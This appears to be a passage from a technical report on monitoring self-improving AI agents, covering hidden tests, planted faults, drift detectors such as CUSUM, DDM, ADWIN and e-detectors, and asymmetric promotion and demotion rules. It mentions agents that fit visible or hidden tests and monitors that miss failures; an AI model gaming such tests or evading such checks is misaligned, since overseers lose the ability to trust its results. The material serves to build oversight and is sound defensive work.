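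Hidden tests are the most direct check on tests the agent wrote or could see. Their author should write them from the requirements, without looking at the agent's code, and run them where the agent has no write access. If candidates keep passing the visible tests but do worse on the hidden ones, the visible tests no longer measure what they should. Feedback from the hidden tests should also be limited, or the agent can gradually fit them too.

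Planted faults show what a verifier misses. A verifier that always returns a score can appear to work, as Wang and Qi's diversity gate did. Zhang and colleagues therefore test benchmark verifiers on attempts known to be right or wrong. For tasks in a computer terminal, these attempts are a reference solution, one that does nothing, a solution cut short and a solution with one output file corrupted. They also delete one check from the verifier and see whether any attempt reveals that it is missing. If none does, the planted faults are not varied enough to test that check.

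The same method measures how often two checks make the same error. Suppose a developer plants 100 faults and runs both checks on all of them, and each check misses 10%. About one fault will get past both checks if their errors are independent, and about ten will if they fail on the same cases. Counting the faults that both miss is more informative than knowing that the checks use different models.

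The results depend on who chooses the faults and how obvious they are. In Seaquest, Codex's checks missed 39% of failures under changes that Cao and colleagues wrote themselves, but 59% under changes written by separate sessions that had not seen the programs. In an experiment cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, agents flagged a tool's explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. Planted faults should therefore include plausible ones, written by someone who doesn't know what the verifier checks.

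Later outcomes can reveal errors that hidden tests and planted faults miss. In one of SEAL's runs, the audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2 after a promotion, while the score in the separate deployment evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The audit was hidden and independent, but it ranked the two versions in the wrong order. A developer can find such cases by saving each verdict and comparing it with how the component performs in use.

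Ordinary use produces outcomes only for promoted candidates, so it can't show how many good ones the verifier rejected. Running a random sample of rejected candidates in a sandbox would help estimate that number. The outcomes should also come from a source that neither the agent nor the verifier controls. For the invoice skill, that could be payments that suppliers later dispute.

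## What a detection window can and cannot see

Once a component is in use, a monitor has to turn its record of successes and failures into a decision to keep or demote it. A common rule is to demote the component after k failures in its last n runs. The rule is easy to explain, and its error rates follow from a short calculation. If each run fails independently with probability p, the number of failures X in n runs follows the binomial distribution:

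```
P(X = x) = C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

chance of a false alarm  =  P(X ≥ k) at the healthy failure rate
chance of a miss         =  P(X ≤ k − 1) at the drifted failure rate
```

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to arrange x failures among n runs. The invoice-matching skill fails on 2% of runs when healthy and on 10% after the supplier changes its layout. With a window of 50 runs, the rule makes these errors:

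| Failures that trigger demotion (k) | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.8% | 11% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 43% |

The choice of k depends on how much harm each kind of error does. But both columns describe one check of one window, and the last column assumes that all 50 runs came after the drift began. A monitor in use checks repeatedly, which changes the figures in both columns.

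### How false alarms add up

At k = 4, each window has a 1.8% chance of a false alarm, so a monitor that checks 20 separate windows has about a 30% chance (1 − 0.982^20) of raising at least one. Twenty windows cover 1,000 runs, which is ten days of work for a skill that handles 100 invoices a day.

Many monitors instead check after every run, so each window shares 49 of its 50 runs with the one before. The chance of a false alarm in 1,000 runs is then about 60%, twice the figure for separate windows, because overlapping windows also catch clusters that a boundary would have split. If two failures fall at the end of one separate window and two at the start of the next, neither window reaches four, but an overlapping window can contain all four. Treating the 951 overlapping windows as independent would greatly overestimate the chance of a false alarm, putting it near 100%.

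A more useful measure of false alarms is the average run length, the average number of runs before the rule fires on a healthy component.

| k | Average run length, separate windows | Average run length, check after every run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 640 | about 340 |
| 4 | 2,800 | about 1,100 |
| 5 | 15,600 | about 4,500 |

False alarms arrive almost at random, so one can come well before the average run length. A healthy skill with an average run length of 1,100 has about a 63% chance of being demoted within 1,100 runs.

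Checking after every run also catches drift sooner. Suppose the skill's last 50 runs were all clean when its failure rate jumped to 10%. The rule with k = 4 then takes about 42 runs on average to detect the drift. It fails to detect it within 100 runs only 3.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% for two separate windows. The 25% in the first table is the chance that a single full window misses the drift. Later windows will usually catch it, so the main concern is how much damage the skill does in the meantime.

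### Short and long windows

A longer window reduces sampling noise, so it can reveal a smaller change, but it also mixes recent runs with more old ones. The table compares these effects using thresholds of four failures in 50 runs and nine in 200, which give nearly the same false-alarm rate per window. It shows the chance that each window is at or above its threshold when the monitor checks.

| State of the skill | Four failures in 50 runs | Nine failures in 200 runs |
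|---|---|---|
| Healthy, failing on 2% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 25 runs after a jump to 10% | 35% | 15% |
| Failing on 10% throughout the window | 75% | 99.9% |
| Failing on 5% throughout the window | 24% | 67% |

Shortly after the jump, the long window does worse because it still contains 175 healthy runs. Once it contains only drifted runs, it detects even the rise to 5% two-thirds of the time.

This comparison favors the long window, which takes four times as long to fill. In the same 200 runs, a monitor could check four separate windows of 50, and at least one of them would also catch the rise to 5% about 67% of the time. The long window's advantage is that a healthy skill has only a 2.0% chance of triggering a false alarm, compared with 6.9% across the four short windows.

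A monitor can use both a short and a long window. An alarm at three failures in ten runs would catch a skill that had stopped working altogether, and a healthy skill fails that often in only about 0.1% of ten-run windows. The monitor would use the long window to look for smaller changes. Each extra rule adds false alarms, so the designer has to calculate the average run length for all the rules together.

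### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, replaces the fixed window with a running score. The score rises after a failure and falls after a success, by amounts that depend on how likely each outcome is before and after drift. With a healthy failure rate p0 of 2% and a drifted rate p1 of 10%, the steps are:

```
after a failure:  S = max(0, S + ln(p1 / p0))              = max(0, S + 1.609)
after a success:  S = max(0, S + ln((1 − p1) / (1 − p0)))  = max(0, S − 0.085)
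```

A failure is five times as likely from the drifted skill as from the healthy one, so it adds ln 5, or 1.609. A success is only slightly less likely from the drifted skill, so it subtracts very little. About 19 successes cancel one failure. With an alarm threshold of 3.5, a short run of work might go like this:

| Runs | Outcome | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 1.61 |
| 2–11 | Ten successes | 0.76 |
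| 12 | Failure | 2.37 |
| 13–17 | Five successes | 1.94 |
| 18 | Failure | 3.55, so the monitor demotes the skill |

The floor at zero prevents a good record from delaying the alarm. Without it, 1,000 straight successes would lower the score to −85. If the skill then began to fail on 10% of runs, the score would rise by 0.084 per run on average and take about another 1,000 runs to return to zero.

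At a threshold of 3.5, CUSUM has an average run length of about 1,100 for this skill. The rule of four failures in the last 50 runs has nearly the same average run length when the monitor checks after every run. The table compares their average detection delays, with CUSUM starting from a score of zero and the rule starting from a clean window.

| Failure rate after the drift | CUSUM | Four failures in the last 50 |
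|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 127 runs | about 123 runs |
| 10% | about 38 runs | about 42 runs |
| 100% | 3 runs | 4 runs |

As Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo explain in *E-detectors* (2022), no rule with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM, provided that the distributions before and after the change are known exactly. For the invoice skill, CUSUM's gain over a well-chosen window is small. It disappears at a failure rate of 5%, because this CUSUM is tuned for 10%, and at 5% the successes lower the score about as fast as the failures raise it. A lower p1 would improve detection of smaller drift but slow the response to large drift.

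### Methods that learn the healthy rate

CUSUM needs the healthy failure rate in advance, which a developer may not know for a new skill. The drift detection method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) propose in *Learning with Drift Detection*, estimates it from the component's own record. After run i, it calculates the failure rate so far, p, and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It remembers the values of p and s from the point where their sum was lowest:

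```
warning:  p + s ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min
drift:    p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min
```

DDM was designed for programs that learn from a stream of examples. When the sum reaches the drift level, the program replaces its model with one trained on the examples since the warning. If the sum falls back before then, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm. An agent platform could demote the component at the drift level and use the runs since the warning to write a repair.

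The two levels correspond roughly to 95% and 99% confidence at a single check, so DDM does not guarantee any average run length. It assumes that each run's outcome arrives before the next decision and that the failure count is approximately normal, which Gama and colleagues accept after 30 examples. Thirty is too few when failures are rare, because a skill that fails on 2% of runs has a 55% chance of completing its first 30 without a failure. Both p_min and s_min are then zero, and a literal version of the rule reports drift no later than the first failure.

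A long record causes the opposite problem, because p averages over the component's whole history. Suppose a skill's failure rate jumps from 2% to 10%, and failures arrive exactly at the expected rate. DDM then needs about 116 more runs to reach the drift level if the skill had 1,000 healthy runs before the jump, and about 350 if it had 10,000. Components with the longest records would therefore be the slowest to be demoted.

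Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets, where retraining after an alarm often helped a lot. On one dataset, a neural network's final error fell from 35.1% to 0.2%, but a simpler learner gained little or nothing on several datasets. DDM also raised no alarm on census data that should not have contained drift. These results support retraining after an alarm, but because the tests measured the final model's errors, they give little evidence of how often DDM would wrongly demote a component that rarely fails.

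ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids the long-memory problem by discarding old runs when they no longer resemble recent ones. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that the user does not have to guess how fast changes will come. It works as follows:

1. Add the latest outcome to the window.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, at many different points.
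3. If the failure rates of any two parts differ by more than noise can explain, drop the oldest runs and test again.
4. Otherwise, keep the whole window, which grows as long as nothing changes.

ADWIN has bounds on false positives and false negatives. The basic proof assumes independent outcomes, and the false-positive bound applies to each step, so it is not an average run length. ADWIN also reacts to improvement, so a demotion rule should fire only if the newer part of the window has a higher failure rate than the older part.

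A detection window needs more data because the failure rates aren't specified in advance. In the simplest version, the allowance for noise uses Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for any outcomes between 0 and 1. With a 5% error setting, the proof guarantees a 95% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 10% only if the window holds nearly 9,000 runs on each side of the change. Versions that account for the low variance of rare failures need far fewer runs, but still more than a CUSUM that is given both rates.

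The window may also keep some old runs after it shrinks, so its average can differ from the true current rate. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that, ignoring logarithmic factors, this error is at most proportional to one over the square root of the number of runs since the change.

### E-detectors

The average run lengths above assume independent runs. E-detectors, which Shin and colleagues introduced, give a guarantee without that assumption. They build on the same kind of running bet as PACE, ZayxShawn's promotion gate. PACE starts one bet when a test begins. Drift can begin at any run, so one form of e-detector starts a new bet of 1 at every run and adds up the value of all of them:

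```
M = L × (previous M + 1)

L = 5 after a failure
L = 0.918 after a success
```

The multipliers are the likelihood ratios whose logarithms CUSUM adds up. If the skill is healthy, no bet grows on average, so the total after n runs averages at most n. A monitor that fires when the total reaches 1,000 therefore has an average run length of at least 1,000.

The guarantee allows runs to depend on one another and the failure rate to vary. But while the skill is healthy, the chance that the next run fails, given everything that has happened so far, must never exceed 2%. If one failed invoice means that the next one from the same supplier will probably fail too, the chance exceeds 2% at that moment and the guarantee no longer holds. A designer can restore the guarantee by raising the 2% ceiling, but this makes real drift harder to detect.

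The guarantee also makes the alarm slower. A CUSUM with the same protection needs a threshold of ln 1,000, or 6.9, instead of 3.5. Its average delay for the invoice skill roughly doubles, from 38 runs to nearly 80. If the runs are independent, its average run length is more than 30,000, far above the 1,000 the designer asked for.

Shin and colleagues recommend adding up the bets, as in the formula above, rather than keeping only the largest, as the CUSUM-style version does. At the same threshold, the sum never fires later than the CUSUM-style version. They illustrate this with the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that improved sharply in the 2014–15 season. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the sum detected the improvement in March 2015 and the CUSUM-style version in February 2016.

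A designer who doesn't know how large the drift will be can average several e-detectors, each tuned to a different size, and the guarantee still holds. According to the review *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the number needed depends on the alarm threshold and on the gap between healthy and drifted behaviour.

Shin and colleagues also describe a stricter option that limits the chance of even one false alarm, however long the component runs. The detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the drift, so a monitor that runs for years would respond more slowly to late drift than to early drift.

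### When outcomes arrive late or never

All of these methods count failures, so they can't respond to a failure that nobody has recorded. If the company learns of a wrong match only when a supplier disputes the payment 30 days later, a skill that handles 100 invoices a day completes 3,000 runs before anyone records the first failure after the drift. The statistical delay adds another 38 or 42 runs, and a better detection rule can shorten only this delay.

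Missing outcomes do more harm if the monitor counts them as successes. If suppliers dispute only four in ten wrong payments, for example, the skill's apparent failure rate after the drift is 4% instead of 10%. The chance that a full window of 50 contains at least four recorded failures then falls from 75% to 14%. Lowering the threshold helps only if suppliers keep reporting the same share of failures, because the skill appears to improve when a supplier stops checking its payments.

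Leaving out runs with no recorded outcome can also bias the failure rate, because the recorded ones may be mostly failures. Having a person check a random sample of runs gives an unbiased rate, but if the sample covers one run in ten, it takes about 420 runs to apply a rule that requires 42 outcomes.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which classifies failures of measurement in AI systems, describes a case in which nobody was recording the relevant outcomes. In March 2023, developers using OpenAI's GPT-4 reported that it had begun to follow instructions differently and write code in a different style, although OpenAI had not announced an update. The paper estimates that about 168 hours, or one week, passed before reports on a developer forum revealed the change. No production monitor had raised an alert. An agent that handles 100 tasks a day would have completed about 700 in that time. The paper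 suggests watching signals that are available immediately, such as output length and similarity to earlier outputs.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to signals of this kind. The method learns what healthy runs look like and adds up how surprising each new signal is, so it needs no examples of failure. It also checks that every figure the agent states comes from a tool result, which catches one kind of error directly. Surprise is a less reliable sign of error, because an unusual run may still be correct. The general monitor that Cao and colleagues tested often raised such false alarms about programs that still worked. An alarm based on surprise is therefore a better reason to check a component's recent outputs than to demote it.

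### When runs are few, grouped or changing

A rarely used skill may not produce enough evidence for any of these rules. At five runs a week, a delay of 42 runs lasts more than eight weeks. Self-improvement makes this worse because each newly promoted version starts with no record. If the agent replaces a skill every 30 runs, a 50-run window never fills with runs from one version. Keeping the old version's runs would fill the window, but they are evidence about a different component.

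Correlated failures make both errors more likely. Take an extreme case in which invoices arrive in batches of ten from one supplier, and each batch passes or fails as a whole. A window of 50 now contains five independent results, and one failed batch is enough to exceed the threshold of four:

| Runs in the window | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 independent invoices | 1.8% | 25% |
| Five batches of ten | 9.6% | 59% |

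The healthy and drifted failure rates are the same in both rows. The monitor should count failed batches here, and it will need many more invoices to reach a decision. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that dependence is normal in deployed systems because users adapt their requests to earlier answers and tools feed their results into later steps. Xie would therefore monitor the whole sequence of interactions and look for a change in how the system behaves given its history.

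The mix of tasks can also change. Suppose the skill fails on 1% of ordinary invoices and 11% of scanned ones. If one invoice in ten is scanned, its overall failure rate is 2%. If half are scanned, the rate rises to 6%, although the skill performs exactly as before on each type. The rise is real and counts as drift if it lasts, but restoring an earlier version of the skill would probably not help. Sending scanned invoices to a person might reduce the failures.

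A change in the mix of inputs can also hide a decline in performance. If scanned invoices disappear while the failure rate on ordinary ones rises from 1% to 2%, the overall rate stays at 2%. Counting each type separately reveals the change, but leaves fewer runs in each count.

Finally, the baseline may be wrong or may change. A developer who saw two failures in 100 test runs would estimate a healthy failure rate of 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. If the true rate is 3%, an alarm threshold of four failures in 50 runs has a false-alarm rate of 6.3%, more than three times the planned rate.

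*Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways to set the baseline. Fixed limits come from an initial period and suit a stable system. Adaptive limits come from a recent window and move with the system, which avoids constant alarms when normal behaviour changes over time. However, they can also move with a gradual decline and fail to detect it. Suppose the invoice skill's failure rate rises steadily from 2% to 10% over 2,000 runs, and the monitor compares the last 50 runs with the 200 before them. The average difference is half a percentage point, far too small to detect in 50 runs. Also comparing recent runs with the failure rate at promotion would eventually reveal the full rise of eight percentage points.

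An alarm may also mean that the baseline is out of date. Xie suggests that guarantees from before a change may need to be suspended and rebuilt for the new conditions. Xie also lists responses short of withdrawing the whole system: recalibration, a fallback, an audit, a human review or the suspension of one feature.

### Checking a skill's assumptions instead of its failures

A monitor can look directly for some causes of drift. A skill may rely on a web address, a software version or a particular setting, and a program can check whether these have changed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills by Jiang, Li and colleagues, places drift detection in the last stage of a skill's life, when its owner revises, replaces or retires it. These checks can start that process before the skill fails.

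SkillGuard, the monitor that Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) present in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, takes this approach. Their main point is that most changes don't matter. A version number in a comment can go out of date harmlessly, but the same number in an installation command may stop the skill from working. SkillGuard therefore decides what role each value plays before it checks whether the value has changed:

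1. Pattern matching finds explicit mentions of things outside the skill, such as web addresses, software packages and settings.
2. A language model adds implicit assumptions, such as an expected response format, and marks each item as operational or incidental.
3. SkillGuard ignores the incidental items and compares the operational ones with a list of known changes or with live sources, such as package registries.
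4. If an operational assumption no longer holds, it reports the assumption and the line of the skill that relies on it.

Fan and colleagues first gave SkillGuard lists of known changes. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of drifted cases that a method finds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaffected cases that it flags.

| Method | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
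|---|---|---|---|
| SkillGuard, best of five models | 100% | 76% | 0% |
| Extracting assumptions in a single pass | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| Comparing old and new text | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Checking every value, whatever its role | 60% | 30% | 40% |

The gap between the first and last rows supports judging a value's role first. SkillGuard raised no false alarms on 599 cases without relevant drift. Of these, 349 were identical copies or differed only in layout, so the other 250, in which a value had changed harmlessly, are the harder test. Zero false alarms in 250 cases is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.5%.

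The recall figure is less certain. It ranges from 24% to 76% across the five models. The best model's results by type of change add up to only 42 cases, of which it found 32, so the 95% interval for its recall is 62% to 88%. That model found all eight changes to web addresses and version numbers, but only three of five changes to data formats.

Fan and colleagues then ran SkillGuard on 49 real skills without giving it any information about what had changed. They had already labeled 22 of the skills as drifted and 27 as not drifted. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, 12 of them correctly, for a precision of 86% and a recall of 55%. With so few alarms, the 95% interval for precision runs from 57% to 98%.

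A later review judged the two apparent false alarms to be real drift as well, though Fan and colleagues kept the lower figure as their main result. One of the two was a redirected documentation page, which Fan and colleagues give as an example of a change that can be harmless. SkillGuard's precision is therefore the share of its alarms that identify a broken assumption, whether or not the skill fails more often as a result. A broken assumption is a good reason to re-test a skill at once, but a developer who demoted every flagged skill might withdraw some that still worked.

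SkillGuard and a failure window miss different things. SkillGuard doesn't need data on outcomes, and it can flag a skill that nobody has used for months. But it can check only assumptions that the skill's text reveals and that some outside source can confirm. No public registry would show that a supplier had moved the order number on its invoices, so the company would still have to count failures to detect that change.

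SkillGuard's reports also help with repair. When Fan and colleagues told a language model only that a skill was out of date, it fixed 2 of 20 in one attempt. When they gave it SkillGuard's report, with the failed assumption and its location, it fixed 25 of 32. With a plain description of the change, it fixed 12 of 20, and the difference between those last two results could be due to chance. The test checked only whether the new value had replaced the old one in the text, so a repaired skill still has to pass the gate like any other candidate.

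## How much more readily demotion should fire than promotion

To set a detection rule's threshold, the designer has to consider its error rates and decide how much harm each kind of error does. AWS's template treats keeping a bad component in use as the worse error, and a short calculation can express that judgement in numbers.

### One threshold seen from two sides

Suppose that leaving a bad component in use until the next decision costs 20 units, and withdrawing a good one for the same period costs 1. If q is the probability that the component is good, it should be in use when the expected loss from withdrawing it exceeds the expected loss from keeping it:

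```
q × 1 > (1 − q) × 20,   which means   q > 20/21 = 95.2%
```

The designer should therefore promote a candidate only if it is at least 95.2% likely to be good, and demote a component once it is more than 4.8% likely to be bad. These are the same threshold, since a component that is 4.8% likely to be bad is 95.2% likely to be good. Applying it consistently means requiring strong evidence to promote a component but only a slight suspicion to demote it.

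The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The threshold is 80% at a ratio of 4 and 99% at a ratio of 100. The ratio should be low for an invoice skill that drafts payments for a person to approve, and high for one that sends the money itself.

The 95.2% is the probability that a component is good given all the evidence, including how often similar components turn out to be good. It differs from the 5% error level in PACE, which limits how often a useless candidate passes. In the earlier example, the gate tests a repair to the invoice skill on 100 invoices. A working repair fails on 2% of them and a useless one on 10%. If half of all repairs work, a repair with three failures is 97% likely to be good and one with four is 85% likely, so the gate should allow up to three. If only one repair in four works, a repair with three failures is only 91% likely to be good, so the gate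 should allow up to two.

The same threshold gives a different count for a skill already in use. If drift occurs once in 5,000 runs, it occurs once in 100 windows of 50 runs, so the chance of drift in a given window is about 1% before its results are known. Three failures in the window raise that chance to 2.3%, and four raise it to 11%. The monitor should therefore demote the skill at four failures.

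The gate rejects a repair that fails on 4% of its test runs, while the monitor keeps a skill that has just failed on 6%. The two differ because the designer knew beforehand that half the repairs are useless and that a skill in use has rarely drifted. Demotion should require a much lower probability that something is wrong than promotion requires that everything is right, but it may still take more failures to demote a skill than to reject a repair.

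### How switching costs open a gap

A single threshold works badly when the probability that a skill is healthy hovers around it. If the monitor updates its estimate after every run, one failure lowers that probability from 99% to 95.19%, just below the exact threshold of 95.24%. One successful test run then raises it to 95.57%, above the threshold again. A healthy skill fails about once in 50 runs, so the system could keep withdrawing and restoring it needlessly.

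Every switch also has a cost, such as new tests, a person's review or interrupted work. If a switch in either direction costs s units, it is worthwhile only when the expected gain is larger than s:

```
promote when   q > (20 + s) / 21
demote when    q < (20 − s) / 21
```

| Cost of a switch (s) | Promote if the chance it is good exceeds | Demote if the chance it is bad exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 4.8% |
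| 0.25 | 96.4% | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 97.6% | 7.1% |
| 0.9 | 99.5% | 9.0% |

The gap between the two thresholds is called hysteresis. At s = 0.5, the skill in the example stays in use after one failure, but a second consecutive failure lowers its probability of being healthy to 80% and triggers demotion.

Hysteresis delays demotion as well as promotion. A component has to look worse before the system withdraws it, and the component does harm in the meantime. The delay may be small in practice. With windows of 50 invoices, the system still demotes the component at four failures in every row of the table, because the probability of drift rises from 2.3% at three failures to 11% at four.

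Restoring a saved incumbent may take almost no effort, while promotion requires tests and a review. The whole gap then belongs on the promotion side, with promotion above 97.6% and demotion still at 4.8%. A gap on the demotion side makes sense only when withdrawal is disruptive, for example because it would abandon a batch of half-finished payments.

The formula covers only one period, in which a good component gains 1 unit, so promotion would never be worthwhile at a switching cost of 1 or more. A designer should spread the switching cost over the time the component is likely to stay in use. For a component that lasts 20 periods, a review cost of 5 units comes to only 0.25 units per period.

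### How factories switch between levels of inspection

Quality inspectors have used asymmetric switching rules for decades. A buyer who receives goods in batches, or lots, tests a sample from each lot and rejects the lot if the sample contains too many defective items. The buyer tests more strictly when the producer's record gets worse and less strictly when it improves. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), known as MIL-STD-105E, sets out when to switch:

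| Switch | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Normal to reduced inspection | The last 10 lots all passed, their samples contained few enough defective items, production is steady, and the buyer wants to reduce inspection |
| Reduced to normal | One rejected lot, a borderline sample, irregular production or another good reason |
| Normal to tightened | Two rejected lots among five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five accepted lots in a row |
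| Tightened to no acceptance at all | Five rejected lots during one period of tightened inspection |

A producer needs at least ten good lots to earn reduced inspection and loses it after one rejected lot, but losing it only means larger samples. Tightened inspection begins after two rejections close together, and acceptance stops altogether after five. The standard requires more evidence for steps that cost the producer more, as the cost calculation recommends.

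The rule for tightened inspection also separates good producers from bad ones fairly well. If the buyer rejects 5% of a producer's lots and the lots are independent, it takes about 128 lots on average for two rejections to fall within five lots. At a 30% rejection rate, it takes about eight.

ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the latest edition of the international standard ISO 2859-1, explains the asymmetry. The switch to tightened inspection is automatic because it protects the consumer, while less inspection is an incentive for the producer that the responsible authority decides whether to grant. According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, the international standard uses the same counts as the American standard for every switch except the move to reduced inspection, which requires a running score of at least 30. The 2026 edition also adds a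 level at which inspectors skip some lots. A producer can reach this level from reduced inspection but returns from it directly to normal inspection.

These standards can guide the structure of a rule but not its numbers, because they assume a steady series of similar lots and a buyer who can tell whether each sampled item is defective. A self-improving agent may replace a component before it has done ten comparable batches of work, and the outcome of a run may stay unknown for weeks. More usefully, the first response to a bad result under these standards is closer checking. An agent platform could likewise require a person to approve a skill's output for a while before withdrawing the skill.

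### A rule that reacts only to sudden drops

Fast demotion can still fail if it depends on the wrong signal. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested an asymmetric rule called TRAP, which gives an agent one of six levels of authority. At each interval, TRAP calculates a readiness score from three signals between 0 and 1:

```
score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

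score fell by more than 0.10 since the last interval:
    lower the authority at once to the level that matches the score
score was at least 0.05 above the top of the current level
for three intervals in a row:
    raise the authority by one level
otherwise:
    leave the authority unchanged
```

The levels change at scores of 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, so an agent with a score of 0.55 belongs at level 3. If its score falls to 0.25 in one interval, TRAP moves it straight to level 1. It then needs three consecutive readings of at least 0.40 to reach level 2.

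Shihab and colleagues compared TRAP with a symmetric rule that needs three readings in a row to move in either direction, and requires the score to be more than 0.05 below a level before the agent loses it. They ran both on the same 100 synthetic records of 100 intervals each. In every record, the agent's condition worsened at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. They counted how long the agent had more authority than its score justified during those 20 intervals.

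In the main experiment the decline was sudden. In a later experiment, the researchers spread the same decline, about 0.31 points on average, over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. The table gives the average number of intervals, out of 20, with excess authority.

| Length of the decline | TRAP | Symmetric rule | Authority never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 0.81 | 9.79 | 19.85 |
| 5 intervals | 18.92 | 10.12 | 19.05 |
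| 10 intervals | 18.15 | 10.28 | 17.89 |
| 20 intervals | 15.89 | 9.85 | 15.41 |

After a sudden decline, TRAP cut authority in the same interval every time, while the symmetric rule made its first cut two intervals later and often needed more than one cut. After a gradual decline, TRAP did no better than leaving authority unchanged. It lowered the agent's level in only 4 of the 300 records with a gradual decline, all from the five-interval decline, where one step happened to exceed 0.10.

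This happens because TRAP responds to the size of a single drop and never checks how low the score has become. An agent whose score slides from 0.55 to 0.25 in ten steps of 0.03 stays at level 3, even though it ends up as low as one that drops there at once. Lowering the drop threshold would catch some of these declines, but a slow enough decline would still get through, and ordinary variation would trigger more false alarms. A baseline that moves with the agent's recent performance has a similar weakness.

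TRAP's excess authority fell as the decline became longer, which contradicted the researchers' prediction. This happened because a score that falls slowly takes longer to drop below the agent's current level, so fewer of the 20 intervals count as excess.

TRAP also raised authority sooner once conditions improved, after 10.7 intervals on average compared with 17.1 for the other rule. Both rules use the same test for a promotion, so the difference comes from where the agent starts. TRAP had often moved the agent to a lower level, where a recovering score qualifies for the next level sooner. A larger share of TRAP's promotions after the decline came while the trust signal was still below 0.60 (55.5%, compared with 48.0%).

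Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger that depends on the score's level, but they did not test it. If this trigger were the symmetric rule's downward test, TRAP could still react at once to a sudden drop and would also respond to a slow one. The number of extra false alarms this would cause is unknown.

The experiment used simulated signals and no real agent, and its levels of authority carried no actual permissions, so we can't infer much from its averages about how much harm TRAP would prevent or allow in use. The weakness follows directly from the rule, though, and doesn't depend on the simulation.

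### The case for slow demotion

Needless demotions also do harm, most obviously through lost work. If each one takes the invoice skill out of use for 100 runs, a monitor that checks separate windows of 50 runs and demotes at three failures would keep a healthy skill out of use about 14% of the time. Demoting at four failures would reduce this to 3.4%, and demoting at five would reduce it to 0.6%.

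New components pose a further problem because they produce no evidence when they aren't running. A rule that withdrew new invoice skills at their first failure would remove nearly two-thirds of the healthy ones within 50 runs, and the designer would never learn how good they were.

Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite approach to quick demotion. Their method, TrackRL, trains a small language model on household and coding tasks while it builds up a library of written skills. The model attempts each task eight times, and TrackRL decides at random which of the relevant skills to show it in each attempt. A skill's utility is the difference in success rate between attempts with the skill and attempts without it. TrackRL removes a skill as harmful only if

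```
utility + 2 × standard error < 0
and the skill has been through at least 10 comparisons
```

The left side of the first line is the upper confidence bound on the skill's utility, so TrackRL removes a skill only when even this optimistic estimate is below zero. If the standard error is 0.05, TrackRL keeps the skill until its measured utility falls below −0.10, while a rule that kept only skills with proven benefits would remove it at anything below +0.10. Zhu and colleagues found that utility estimates cluster near zero as evidence accumulates, so the choice between these rules affects much of the library.

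TrackRL removed one skill at a measured utility of −0.11 and kept another with a utility of 0.07 after 310 comparisons, which were enough to show a real benefit. A rule that decided after far fewer comparisons might have discarded the second skill.

The cost formula can justify both approaches. During training, a bad skill spoils some practice attempts, but removal is permanent, and TrackRL also blocks new skills that closely resemble one it has removed as harmful. If removing a good skill does 20 times as much harm as keeping a bad one, the formula justifies removal only when the skill is more than 95% likely to be bad. TrackRL's rule is about that cautious, which would be dangerous for a skill that sends payments.

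Zhu and colleagues never tried a faster removal rule, so their experiments don't show that slow removal is better than fast removal. When they kept every skill, success with the library's help on 128 household tasks in familiar rooms fell from 78.1% to 71.9%, a difference of eight tasks that could be due to chance. The model's success without any skills fell from 72.7% to 53.1%, which is harder to explain by chance in the choice of tasks, though training runs can also vary. These results support removing skills at some point, but the cautious rule removed few of them. Most removals happened because the library was full, and for those TrackRL requires only ten comparisons and a measured utility of zero or less.

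*SkillForge* also protects skills from a short run of bad results. It retires a skill only after a minimum number of uses, and a skill with "stable" status has to lose that status first. However, a stable skill whose score falls far enough can lose its status and be retired in the same round of updates. Of the skills that *SkillForge* retired, 57.2% had once been stable. A good record therefore justifies requiring more evidence before demotion, but skills with good records still need monitoring.

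Another way to slow demotion is to be stricter about which failures count. *AECG* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) manages skills that several agents share. When a task succeeds, every skill the agents used gets some credit. When a task fails, a skill's record suffers only if two language-model judges both attribute the failure to that skill with enough confidence. This protects good skills from failures caused by other parts of the system, but it also misses some failures that the skill did cause. If the judges attributed only half of the drifted invoice skill's failures to it, a window of 50 runs would contain at least four counted failures about a quarter of the time, instead of three-quarters.

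Partial demotion avoids some of this trade-off. If an alarm makes the system require a person's approval for the skill's output, the skill keeps working and adding to its record, but most of its mistakes no longer take effect. Withdrawing the skill can then wait for stronger evidence, as it does in the inspection standards. This works only if the reviewer has time to check the output and does so.

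### Choosing k for the invoice skill

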